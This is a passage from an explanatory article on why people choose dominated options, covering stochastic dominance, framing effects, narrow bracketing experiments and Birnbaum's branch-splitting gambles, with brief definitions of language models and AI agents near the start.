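# When people and AI agents choose dominated options because of how the options are described

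## What is a dominated option, and how can a description hide one?

An option is dominated when another available option is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. Suppose an online shop lists the same kettle twice, with the same guarantee and delivery date, at $40 and at $46. The $46 listing is dominated. A buyer who would rather keep the extra $6 has no reason to choose it, and an observer can say so without knowing how rich she is, how she feels about risk or how badly she wants a kettle. Most choices reveal tastes, which nobody can judge right or wrong, but choosing the $46 kettle reveals either a mistake or a difference between the listings that the observer has overlooked.

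Hardly anyone makes that mistake when the two prices are side by side. When experimenters present the same kind of facts in a less convenient form, many people, sometimes a majority, do make it. Psychologists and economists have studied why for some forty years, and the question now extends to software. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer text it receives. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as buying or bidding, on someone's behalf. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

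### Dominance between gambles

Options are harder to compare when their payoffs depend on chance. A state is one possible result of the draw. One gamble dominates another state by state if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. For example, if a dollar is added to one prize in a lottery, the new lottery dominates the old one state by state.

First-order stochastic dominance is a weaker condition than state-by-state dominance. It depends only on the chances of winning each amount, not on which state pays it. Gamble A dominates gamble B if, for every amount, A gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) use a pair of gambles that meets this definition but not the state-by-state one. A computer draws a number from 1 to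 100, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | 18 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers | 42 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gamble A pays more in the two middle columns and Gamble B in the two outer ones, so neither pays more in every state. We can still rank them by adding up the chances.

| Amount | Gamble A: chance of winning at least this | Gamble B: chance of winning at least this |
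|---|---|---|
| €0 | 100% | 100% |
| €9 | 62% | 58% |
| €30 | 20% | 20% |

Gamble A dominates Gamble B even though, on some numbers, B pays €30 and A pays nothing. This is easier to see if we rearrange each gamble's prizes so that the best come first, which leaves the chance of each prize unchanged. Gamble A then pays €30 on numbers 1 to 20, €9 on 21 to 62 and nothing on the rest. Gamble B pays €30 on 1 to 20, €9 on 21 to 58 and nothing on the rest. The two gambles pay the same on 96 numbers, and on the other four A pays €9 and B pays nothing. Such a rearrangement exists whenever one gamble first-order stochastically dominates another. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and who cares only about the amounts and their chances, should therefore take the dominant gamble, whatever their attitude to risk.

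Choosing Gamble B is necessarily a mistake only for someone who cares only about the amounts and their chances. Herweg and colleagues point out that a person who picks Gamble A may get nothing when Gamble B would have paid €30, and someone who dreads that regret could knowingly choose Gamble B. They took the pair from a 1992 experiment by Loomes and colleagues, in which 42% of 90 people chose the dominated gamble (for prizes a third as large, in pounds). Fear of such regret can't justify choosing an option that is dominated state by state, because that option never pays more than the alternative.

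In many pairs of gambles, neither option dominates the other. A 50% chance of €30 is worth €15 on average, but it does not dominate a certain €10, because it gives only a 50% chance of at least €10. A cautious person can prefer the certain €10 and a bold person the gamble without either making an error.

### Four principles, from the easiest to reject to the hardest

Dominance is one of several rules that decision theorists expect a rational chooser to follow. Under the standard theory, expected utility, a person assigns a number to each outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability and chooses the option with the highest total. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman traced the theory to four substantive assumptions and ranked them by how compelling each is as a rule of rational choice.

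Cancellation has the weakest claim. Under this principle, a chooser should disregard any state in which all her options give the same result. If she prefers prize A to prize B, she should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow", because on a dry day she gets nothing either way. Several theorists gave up the principle because of counterexamples by Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961.

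Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who instead prefers C to A will pay a little for each swap in a series and end up with what she started with, but less money. Some theorists dropped transitivity too, mainly so that their theories could account for regret.

Tversky and Kahneman treat dominance as the cornerstone of the theory of how people ought to choose, but they rank description invariance above it. Description invariance is the principle that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Theorists seldom write it down as an assumption. When a theory represents a gamble as a set of amounts with probabilities, it leaves out the wording, which implies that wording makes no difference.

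When experiments showed people breaking cancellation or transitivity, theorists could weaken the theory of rational choice to allow this behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists can't do the same for dominance and invariance, because a theory that allowed people to violate them would be no guide to how anyone should choose. If people regularly break these two rules, we need separate theories of how people choose and how they should choose.

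They ranked the principles by their own judgement and that of other theorists. Later experimenters put the matter to ordinary participants. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered people the chance to let a rule choose for them. About 85% accepted rules of the standard kind, six in all, and only about 10% accepted deliberately absurd opposites. Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left them out, and among 237 participants in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, support spread out a good deal:

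| Rule | Share who let it choose for them |
|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | 83% |
| Transitivity | 68% |
| Consistency (treat gambles with the same chances of the same amounts alike) | 54% |
| Branch independence (a form of cancellation) | 40% |

Dominance, transitivity and cancellation fall in the order Tversky and Kahneman gave them. Consistency demands more than invariance does, so the 54% for consistency is weaker evidence against invariance than it may seem. Two gambles can offer the same chances of the same amounts but pay out on different numbers, which is a real difference to a person who fears regret, whereas merely rewording a gamble gives her no such difference to care about.

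Accepting a rule did little to help people follow it. Of the participants who accepted the dominance rule, 52% broke it at least once in two opportunities, compared with 54% of those who declined it. When people then saw their choices next to the rule, about as many changed their choices to fit the rule as rejected the rule and kept their choices. So people sometimes violate even dominance deliberately, at least with gambles like the pair above, where avoiding regret is a reason to choose the dominated option.

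### When wording changes a choice that could go either way

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes the choice. It breaks invariance by definition, but it need not involve a dominated option, and the most famous medical example does not. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

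Tversky and Kahneman reprint two of the wordings. In the survival wording, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive at one year and 34 at five years. Of 100 radiation patients, all live through treatment, 77 are alive at one year and 22 at five. The mortality wording presents the same outcomes as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 surgery patients dead by those three points, and 0, 23 and 78 radiation patients. Of the people who read the survival wording, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality wording. The change in wording affected physicians as much as patients.

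Neither treatment dominates. More patients survive the first year with radiation, but more are alive after five years with surgery, so a patient can reasonably choose either, depending on which period matters more to her. But she has no good reason to let her choice depend on whether the leaflet gives the number of patients who survive or the number who die. Each person in the study read only one wording, so nobody gave contradictory answers. If the two groups were alike, though, at least 26 in every 100 people would have chosen differently had they read the other leaflet.

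There is serious doubt about whether the change of wording in this example "leaves the facts the same". Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the study with Italian students and got an even larger shift. They also noticed that some readers of the mortality wording were adding 10, 32 and 66 together, which makes 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato gave the later deaths as additional ones ("22 more", "34 more"), 73% chose surgery in the survival wording and 71% in the mortality wording. With only 45 readers per wording, that comparison could have missed a gap of fifteen points. But in a larger follow-up that used only mortality figures, 17% chose surgery when the deaths were cumulative and 69% when they were additional, and about half the readers of the cumulative version said the numbers were wrong. Much of the lung-cancer effect may therefore come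 from readers who thought the two leaflets reported different facts. Anyone who claims a framing effect has to check that readers understood both descriptions to mean the same thing.

A money problem from Tversky and Kahneman is harder to misread. They asked one group to assume they were $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. They asked another group to assume they were $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 36% took the sure loss. Counting the assumed money, both groups chose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300.

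In both the cancer problem and the money problem, an observer needs answers to both wordings to detect a mistake, and even then cannot tell which answer was wrong. With a dominated choice, one answer is enough to show the mistake. Someone who pays $46 for the $40 kettle loses $6 however the options are worded, and that is a loss for anyone who prefers more money to less.

### Transparent and masked forms

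The two kettles could instead be listed as "$50, less 20%, delivery free" and "$39, plus $7 delivery". The totals are still $40 and $46, but the worse offer now shows the lower starting price. This is a masked form, a description of the same options that makes the dominance hard to see. Listing only the totals is the transparent form, in which a buyer can see the dominance by comparing the options line by line. Experimenters have masked dominance by spreading it over two simultaneous decisions and by merging the branches of a single gamble.

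The violation rate is the share of choices that go to the dominated option. The description effect is the violation rate in the masked form minus the violation rate in the transparent form. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68% of participants chose the dominated gamble in a masked form and 18% chose it in the transparent form, a description effect of 50 percentage points. The subtraction is needed because some online participants click carelessly or misunderstand the task, and would do so under any description.

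What makes a form transparent is harder to pin down than the kettles suggest. Tversky and Kahneman relied on intuition, and critics complained at the time that they never said when people would find a problem transparent. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, found no general definition in the later literature either and proposed one for pairs of gambles. Their transparent form has five properties:

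- it separates whatever the two gambles have in common from what differs;
- it lines up the best differing prize of one gamble with the best of the other, then the next best, and so on down;
- it gives both entries in a column the same probability;
- each row's probabilities add up to one;
- no column has a probability of zero.

For Gambles A and B above, these rules set aside the 96% of the probability where the prizes are the same and leave a single column, which compares a 4% chance of €9 with a 4% chance of nothing. The layout also omits which numbers pay which prize. Leland and colleagues accept this because that information doesn't matter in expected utility theory, but they grant that someone with another theory of rational choice might want to keep it, as a regret theorist would.

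A change of layout can change experts' choices too. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, violated cancellation when he answered one of Allais's problems. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage then wrote the options out as prizes on 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took, and the other 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. He reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error.

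People could protect themselves from misleading descriptions by putting every option in a standard form before choosing. A shopper could reduce each offer to a total price, and a gambler could rewrite each gamble as a table of chances. The original wording would then not affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman call this standard form a canonical representation, and they note that vision produces one without effort, so a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and round. People have no comparable automatic step when making choices. They mostly evaluate options as described, so a dominated option hidden by its description stays hidden unless somebody does the arithmetic.

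### The decoy effect

Marketing researchers also study dominated options, because adding one can change which of the other options people choose. *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games* gives the example of a buyer who is undecided between a $200 printer with $50 cartridges and a $100 printer with $70 cartridges. The shop then adds a $220 printer with $60 cartridges. The new printer is worse than the $200 printer on both counts, but its cartridges are cheaper than the $100 printer's, so only the $200 printer dominates it. Adding it can make the buyer more likely to choose the $200 printer. Huber, Payne and Puto discovered this decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or asymmetric dominance effect, in 1982.

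Few buyers choose the decoy itself. No other printer in the shop dominates the $200 printer, so the buyer who chooses it has a violation rate of zero. She is still inconsistent, because a printer she does not want determines how she ranks the two she was considering. The decoy also works only if she can see that it is worse than the $200 printer, and a masked form obscures that comparison.

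## How can two reasonable choices combine into a dominated one?

A description can also hide dominance by splitting a choice into two decisions. Neither decision contains a dominated option, but one combination of answers is dominated by another. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 undergraduates such a pair and told them to look at both decisions before answering either. The chance draws in the two decisions were independent.

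| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A: gain $240 (84% chose it) | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Second decision | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Neither decision has a right answer on its own. Gamble B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes A gives up $10 on average for certainty. Gamble D loses $750 on average, the same as C, so the choice between them depends only on how someone feels about risk. But each person receives the results of both decisions, and two reasonable choices can add up to a dominated one.

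| Combination | Total result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of gaining $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of gaining $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of gaining $1,000, 37.5% chance of nothing, 56.25% chance of losing $1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together dominate A and D, because they offer the same chances with $10 more in each case. Yet 73% of the students chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two totals instead, the share choosing the worse one fell from 73% to zero. People were very surprised to learn that they had chosen a dominated pair.

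The $10 is lost because D is the same gamble as B with $1,000 taken off both results. Someone who chooses A gives up $10, on average, to avoid the risk in B. If she also chooses D, she takes on that same risk, so the $10 gains her nothing.

Fear of regret can't justify choosing A and D over B and C, though it could for the pair of gambles in the Bonn experiment. If B and D both turn out well, or both turn out badly, choosing A and D leaves her $10 worse off than choosing B and C. If only D turns out well, she is $990 better off, and if only B does, she is $1,010 worse off. The last two cases are equally likely, so she has slightly more to regret if she chooses A and D.

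### Narrow bracketing

Narrow bracketing means deciding each of several simultaneous choices separately, without combining their outcomes. A broad bracketer compares the combinations. The students' answers look like narrow bracketing, because if 84% choose A, 87% choose D and the two answers are independent, 73% will choose both, which is the share Tversky and Kahneman observed. People are commonly cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses, a pattern described by the value function in prospect theory, the two psychologists' theory of choice. Someone who applies those attitudes to each decision separately will choose A and D.

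Narrow bracketing is easy to confuse with correlation neglect, which *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) treats as a separate shortcut. A person who neglects correlation does combine her choices, but treats related risks as if they were independent. Correlation neglect can't explain the dominated choice here, because A and C are certain. A and D together involve only one gamble, as do B and C, so there is no correlation to misjudge.

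### Replications with real and imaginary money

Tversky and Kahneman also ran a small-stakes version with real payments, and 60% chose the dominated combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with 190 people, mostly students. They divided the amounts by 100 and changed dollars to pounds, so A became a gain of £2.40 and D a 75% chance of losing £10. They emailed participants a day before each session to promise a £22 fee, hoping that people would already think of the money as theirs and feel any deduction as a real loss. Each person took part in only one version.

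| Version | People | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amounts, paid | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Small amounts, imaginary | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Amounts 100 times larger, imaginary | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| Small amounts, paid, with all four totals shown | 45 | 0% | 38% |

Real payment made no clear difference, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Showing the totals eliminated the error. The 28% is well below Tversky and Kahneman's 60%, mainly because fewer of the London participants were cautious about the gain, with about half choosing A.

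Rabin and Weizsäcker then gave hypothetical choices to a representative sample of Americans, using the original dollar amounts and three new pairs of decisions. With the original pair, 66% chose the dominated combination when the decisions were presented separately, and 6% did when they saw the four totals. One of the new pairs tested whether people were judging each decision separately. The first decision was between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,100. The second was between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. No possible total is below zero, so a broad bracketer who is cautious about gains should avoid the gamble in the second decision, but two-thirds of respondents took it. Half of all respondents combined it with the certain $1,500, which gives an even chance of $500 or $1,500. The opposite choices would have given an even chance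 of $500 or $1,600.

Narrow bracketing only partly explains the result from another pair of decisions. The first was between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and the second was again between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. About 50% chose the dominated combination when the decisions were separate, but 29% still chose it from a list of the four combined totals, so separating the decisions accounts for only about 21 of the 50 percentage points. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the remaining errors. They wonder whether people liked the dominated total because it contained fewer non-zero amounts, or disliked seeing a $1,000 loss beside a gain of only $100.

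Arithmetic skill made little difference. Respondents who solved three mathematical problems correctly had a violation rate 9% lower than the rest, which could easily be due to chance, and those with a university degree did no better than those without.

### Which attitudes to risk are safe

Tversky and Kahneman's example relies on people who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that neither losses nor a taste for risk is necessary. Their proof uses the risk premium, which is the average payoff of a gamble minus the certain amount a person would accept in its place. Suppose a woman would accept $40 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100, a premium of $10. When the prizes are $1,000 and $1,100 she is more relaxed and would insist on $1,048, a premium of $2. She is cautious in both cases. Now offer her two decisions at once:

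- $41 for certain, or an even chance of $0 or $100. She takes the $41.
- $1,047 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. She takes the gamble.

Together, her choices give her an even chance of $1,041 or $1,141, while the opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $1,047 or $1,147. She has lost $6 whatever happens, because she paid $9 to avoid a risk in one decision and refused to pay $3 to avoid the same risk in the other. The same construction works for any gamble whose risk premium changes when every prize goes up or down by the same amount, and the loss can come arbitrarily close to the change in the premium.

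Only people whose risk premium never changes in this way are safe. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Under expected utility, either the person values an amount *x* at −e^(−*rx*), where *r* measures how cautious she is, or she maximises the average payoff. In the first case, adding $1,000 to every prize multiplies the expected value of −e^(−*rx*) by a constant, e^(−1,000*r*), and raises the certain amount she would accept in place of the gamble by $1,000. An independent gamble from another decision also multiplies the expected value for every option by the same constant, so it cannot change which option she ranks first. She can therefore make each decision separately and still choose the combination she would have chosen by adding up the payoffs from both.

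Most economists doubt that real preferences have this form. Studies usually find that people become less cautious as the amounts rise, although Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that these estimates depend on what researchers assume about bracketing. They estimated typical preferences from their survey and calculated that a narrow bracketer with those preferences could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of decisions, with no loss larger than $1,550 and no gain larger than $2,500. Even if a person takes both decisions into account, some pair will lead her to a dominated combination if she also gives a little weight to each result by itself and her risk aversion is not constant.

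Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, extend these results to people who combine some sources of income but not others. In their model, a person sorts her income sources into brackets, perhaps salary and rent in one and investments in another. She works out the certain amount each bracket is worth to her and adds up those amounts. They prove that she satisfies dominance in every choice only if her preferences are equivalent to those of someone who puts every source in a single bracket.

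This requirement is so strict because risks can be correlated. Imagine two bets on the same coin toss, one that wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and one that does the reverse. Together they always add up to zero. A cautious person who evaluates them separately might value each at −$10 and the pair at −$20, so she would accept a certain loss of $15 to get rid of both. Constant risk aversion doesn't prevent this mistake, because each bet still looks risky by itself.

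If all the income sources are independent, as in the paired decisions, separate brackets are compatible with dominance only if the person's absolute risk aversion is constant and the same in every bracket. The person in the model always respects dominance in choices that affect only sources in the same bracket, so merging two brackets enlarges the set of choices in which she is sure to avoid dominated options.

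### How many people bracket narrowly?

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of their survey respondents bracketed narrowly and 11% broadly. They assumed that everyone in each group had the same attitude to risk, but letting the two groups differ hardly changed the result. The paired decision can't be used to count narrow and broad bracketers person by person. Choosing A and D rules out broad bracketing, but someone who chooses B and D may be considering the combined totals or may simply like risk in both decisions. No pair of answers could show that a person does *not* bracket narrowly, because a narrow bracketer with some attitude to risk could have given any of them.

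In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) ran three experiments in which people's choices could contradict either account. In each of five rounds, participants had one or two budgets to spend on a pair of goods. Their payoff depended on the total they bought in one randomly chosen round. The goods were assets that paid out in different states in one experiment, payments to two anonymous people in another, and fictitious goods with a known cash value for every bundle in the third.

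The tests compare a participant's choices with one another. A narrow bracketer who meets the same budget twice should spend it the same way both times, whatever else the round contains. A broad bracketer cares only about her totals for the round, so she should choose the same totals whenever the same totals are available. She should also never finish with less of both goods than she could have had. A shopper can make this mistake even when no risk is involved. Suppose one shop sells apples for 1 token and pears for 2, another sells apples for 2 and pears for 1, and she has 12 tokens to spend in each shop. If she wants equal numbers and buys four of each fruit in both shops, she ends up with eight apples and eight pears. Her purchases are dominated, because she could have had twelve of each by buying only the cheaper fruit in each shop.

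In one round of the payments experiment, the participants whom Ellis and Freeman classified as narrow bracketers divided a $16 budget almost evenly between the two strangers, giving them $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad bracketers all divided it unevenly, giving $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, but they also gave the second stranger all $12 from the other budget, so each stranger got $14 in total.

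Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants passed the tests for narrow bracketing and 0–16% passed those for broad bracketing. Many people's choices fitted neither account exactly, so Ellis and Freeman also classified each person by the account that described them best, giving less credit to an account that would have fitted almost any behaviour. On that measure, 74% were narrow bracketers, 13% were broad bracketers and 6% fell in between. The share of broad bracketers is close to the 11% that Rabin and Weizsäcker found using very different methods.

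Some narrow bracketers had evidently thought about both parts but still chose part by part. In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both budgets before choosing. More people did so, but the share of broad bracketers hardly rose. About a quarter of the narrow bracketers in one version of the asset experiment had looked at all the information they needed to combine the budgets. In the shopping experiment, a similar share used a calculator to value bundles that they could obtain only by combining the two budgets.

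### What narrow bracketers lose, and who could gain

Narrow bracketing costs people money in these experiments. In the shopping task, where Ellis and Freeman knew what every bundle was worth, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the rounds with two budgets. Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants gave up only 10 pence when they chose A and D for real money. The experimenters set the terms in both cases, and Rabin and Weizsäcker left open whether a business could find narrow bracketers and profit from them.

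Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, hired online workers to decode sequences of letters into numbers and asked how much extra pay they would need to do 30 sequences instead of 15. One group saw the totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 for $7. A second group saw the same offer split into parts. They had to do 15 sequences for $2, and chose between doing no more for an extra $4 and doing 15 more for an extra $5. In one of the experiment's two scenarios, workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, while those who saw the parts wanted $2.07. This suggests that an employer could get the same work for 81 cents less by listing the compulsory part separately.

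The likely reason is that decoding becomes more tiring as it goes on, and people who considered the extra sequences alone priced them as if they came first. A third group, who had no compulsory work, wanted $2.31 for 15 sequences, which was much closer to the second group's price than to the first's. If every sequence were equally tiring and every dollar equally valuable, the description would make no difference, for the same reason that a gambler with constant risk aversion avoids dominated combinations.

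These workers did not choose dominated options, because each saw only one description and someone may reasonably accept $2.07 for the work. But the experiment bears on why people bracket narrowly. Zhang describes narrow bracketing as a shortcut that spares people the effort of searching through every combination. Fallucchi and Kaufmann rule out that explanation for their own workers, because they only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the pay on offer, which is too little effort to be worth avoiding for the money at stake. They also tried telling workers that the extra sequences would come after the compulsory ones. In one scenario this raised the average demand from $2.70 to $2.96, but the difference is too uncertain to count this as a reliable remedy.

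## How can a single gamble be written so that most people choose the worse one?

In the paired decisions, people had to add up the results of two choices to see the dominance. Experimenters can hide dominance equally well in a single choice between two gambles by changing how many separate lines they use to list the same prizes and chances.

### The marble problems

Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 people to choose between two boxes of coloured marbles. The colour of a marble drawn at random from the chosen box determined the payoff.

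| | 90% white | 6% red | 1% green | 1% blue | 2% yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse box | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Better box | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

Each colour is equally common in the two boxes, so people can compare the boxes colour by colour. The better box pays $15 more on green and loses $5 less on blue. All 88 people chose it.

Another 124 people saw the same gambles described with four colours.

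| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse box | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Better box | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

Tversky and Kahneman combined the blue and yellow marbles in the worse box under yellow, because both colors lose $15. In the better box, they combined the red and green marbles, which both win $45, and then used green for the marble that loses $10. The chance of winning or losing each amount is the same as before. Yet 58% of this group chose the worse box, knowing that one in ten of them would play for real. Most also put a higher cash value on it than on the better box.

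Tversky and Kahneman thought the matching colours hid the dominance. Drawing a green marble now wins $30 from the worse box but loses $10 from the better one. Someone who compares the boxes colour by colour therefore sees a $40 advantage for the worse box on green, and a difference of at most one marble in a hundred for the other colours. The worse box also has two winning colours and one losing colour, while the better box has the reverse. They compared the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the shorter of two lines looks longer because of the fins at its ends. Adding a rectangle around the lines lets a viewer work out which is longer, much as the five-colour table lets a reader work out which box is better.

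The evidence for this explanation was weak. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, pointed out that 58% of 124 people is not reliably more than half. If the four-colour version had confused everyone into guessing, about 50% would have chosen the worse box. The two versions also differ in several ways, including the number of colours, the match between them and the balance of wins and losses, so the comparison can't show which change led more people to choose the worse box.

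### Birnbaum's recipe

In 1997 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a recipe for building pairs of gambles in which he expected a clear majority of people to choose the dominated one. The recipe uses two operations on branches, the lines of a gamble's description that each give a prize and its chance. Coalescing merges branches that pay the same amount by adding their probabilities, and splitting does the reverse. Neither changes the chance of winning any amount.

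The recipe starts from a root gamble with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96.

- To make a better gamble, split the lower branch into two 5% chances of $12 and raise one of them to $14. The result, called G+, gives a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96.
- To make a worse gamble, return to the root, split the upper branch into an 85% chance and a 5% chance of $96, and lower the 5% part to $90. The result, called G−, gives a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

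G+ dominates the root and the root dominates G−, so G+ dominates G−. Adding up the chances confirms it.

| Amount | G+: chance of winning at least this | G−: chance of winning at least this |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

G+ pays $87.70 on average and G− pays $87.30. But G+ now lists two poor prizes and one good one, while G− lists two good prizes and one poor one. Birnbaum expected this to make G− more attractive, because in his theory splitting a branch makes it count for more.

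Splitting the branches further makes the dominance plain. Dividing the 90% branch of G+ into 85% and 5% branches, and the 10% branch of G− into two 5% branches, gives both gambles the same set of probabilities, so their prizes can be compared branch by branch.

| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G− | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

G+ pays $6 more in one column, $2 more in another and the same in the rest. The four-branch description is the transparent form, and the three-branch one is the masked form.

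Birnbaum and Navarrete gave 100 undergraduates the masked form and three other pairs built the same way, scattered among about 130 other choices. In the pair above, 73% chose the dominated gamble, G−. In the other three pairs, 61%, 73% and 73% chose the dominated gamble. Guessing can't explain these results. If every student had guessed, about six would have chosen the dominated gamble all four times, but 41 did. The students also wrote down how much they would pay to have their preferred gamble instead of the other. They offered an average of $7.98 for the dominated gamble, counting offers for the dominant one as negative.

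In twelve easier choices, where one gamble simply had a higher prize or a higher chance of the better prize, the same students chose the dominated gamble only 4% of the time. Those choices used different gambles, so the gap between 70% and 4% can't be attributed to description alone. A fairer comparison is with the four-branch version of the original pair, where people choose G− only about 10% of the time. *Risky Decision Making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 40 experiments have reproduced both the high violation rate in the coalesced form and the reversal after splitting.

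Pairs like these rarely arise by chance. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, reports that one gamble dominates the other in about a third of randomly generated pairs with three branches each. But the model that predicts violations for pairs built with the recipe predicts them in fewer than 2 in 10,000 random choices. A 70% violation rate for specially built pairs is therefore weak evidence of how often people choose dominated gambles in general.

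### Changing the display, the colours and the branches

Perhaps people choose G− because they are bad at reading probabilities written as decimals. Children learn to count long before they learn about probability, so some psychologists expected people to do better with numbers of tickets or with pictures. Birnbaum tested several such displays on 3,440 people. Each person saw G+ and G− in both the coalesced and the split form, among other choices. The table gives the violation rates for this pair under six of the displays.

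| How the chances were shown | People | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written probabilities, worst prize first | 172 | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 353 | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets out of 100 | 342 | 71% | 6% |
| A list of 20 equally likely prizes, one line for each amount | 377 | 61% | 9% |
| The same list, with at most ten prizes on a line | 693 | 56% | 13% |
| Chance of winning each prize or more | 445 | 80% | 18% |

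Most people chose the dominated gamble in the coalesced form, and few did in the split form, whichever display they saw. The share choosing it was 43 to 65 percentage points higher in the coalesced form. Listing the best prize first instead of the worst made little difference.

Even when the gambles were shown as lists of 20 prizes, 61% of people chose G−, the worse one. G+ had eighteen tickets for $96, one for $14 and one for $12. G− had seventeen for $96, one for $90 and two for $12. Crossing out the matching tickets shows that G+ is better without any arithmetic, because it leaves $96 and $14 in G+ against $90 and $12 in G−. When Birnbaum allowed no more than ten prizes on a line, the $96 tickets took up two lines in each gamble, and a slightly smaller share of people chose G−. People seem to have treated each line as a branch and largely ignored how many tickets were on it.

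The last display in the table, which gives the chance of winning each prize or more, raised violations the most, even though its figures prove the dominance. The violation rate was 80% for people who saw it, compared with 59% for a control group who saw ordinary written probabilities. Birnbaum had expected it to reduce violations, since it does the adding for the reader. One possible reason it didn't is that each gamble has a different middle prize. A reader who compares the two descriptions line by line sees a 95% chance of at least $14 next to a 90% chance of at least $90, which makes G− look better. The figures help only if the reader compares the chances of winning the *same* amount.

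Birnbaum also separated the two changes that Tversky and Kahneman had made together. He gave 157 undergraduates recipe gambles in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. The corresponding branches of the two gambles sometimes had matching colours, and sometimes every branch had a different colour.

| | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours in both gambles | 74.6% | 14.6% |
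| Different colours throughout | 74.1% | 16.6% |

Matching the colours made almost no difference, while splitting the branches lowered the violation rate by about 59 points. This suggests that merging the marbles did more than matching the colours to hide the dominance in the original problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Birnbaum's gambles had no losses, whereas in the original problem the same colour could mean a gain in one box and a loss in the other.

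*Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability* (Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom, 2008) found that most people still chose the dominated gamble with each of two graphical displays. Two of Birnbaum's later co-authors had been confident that better graphics would prevent this. One display drew each gamble as a bar chart, with the height of each bar showing the chance of a prize. The other showed columns of tickets, lined up so that readers could cancel the matching ones by eye.

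### When one gamble pays more and the other pays less

Matching colours only make two gambles look connected, but in other experiments the same event determines what both options pay. For example, an option that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails dominates one that pays $9 on heads and $1 on tails, because it pays a dollar more either way. It also dominates an option that pays $1 on heads and $9 on tails, even though the dominated option pays $7 more on tails.

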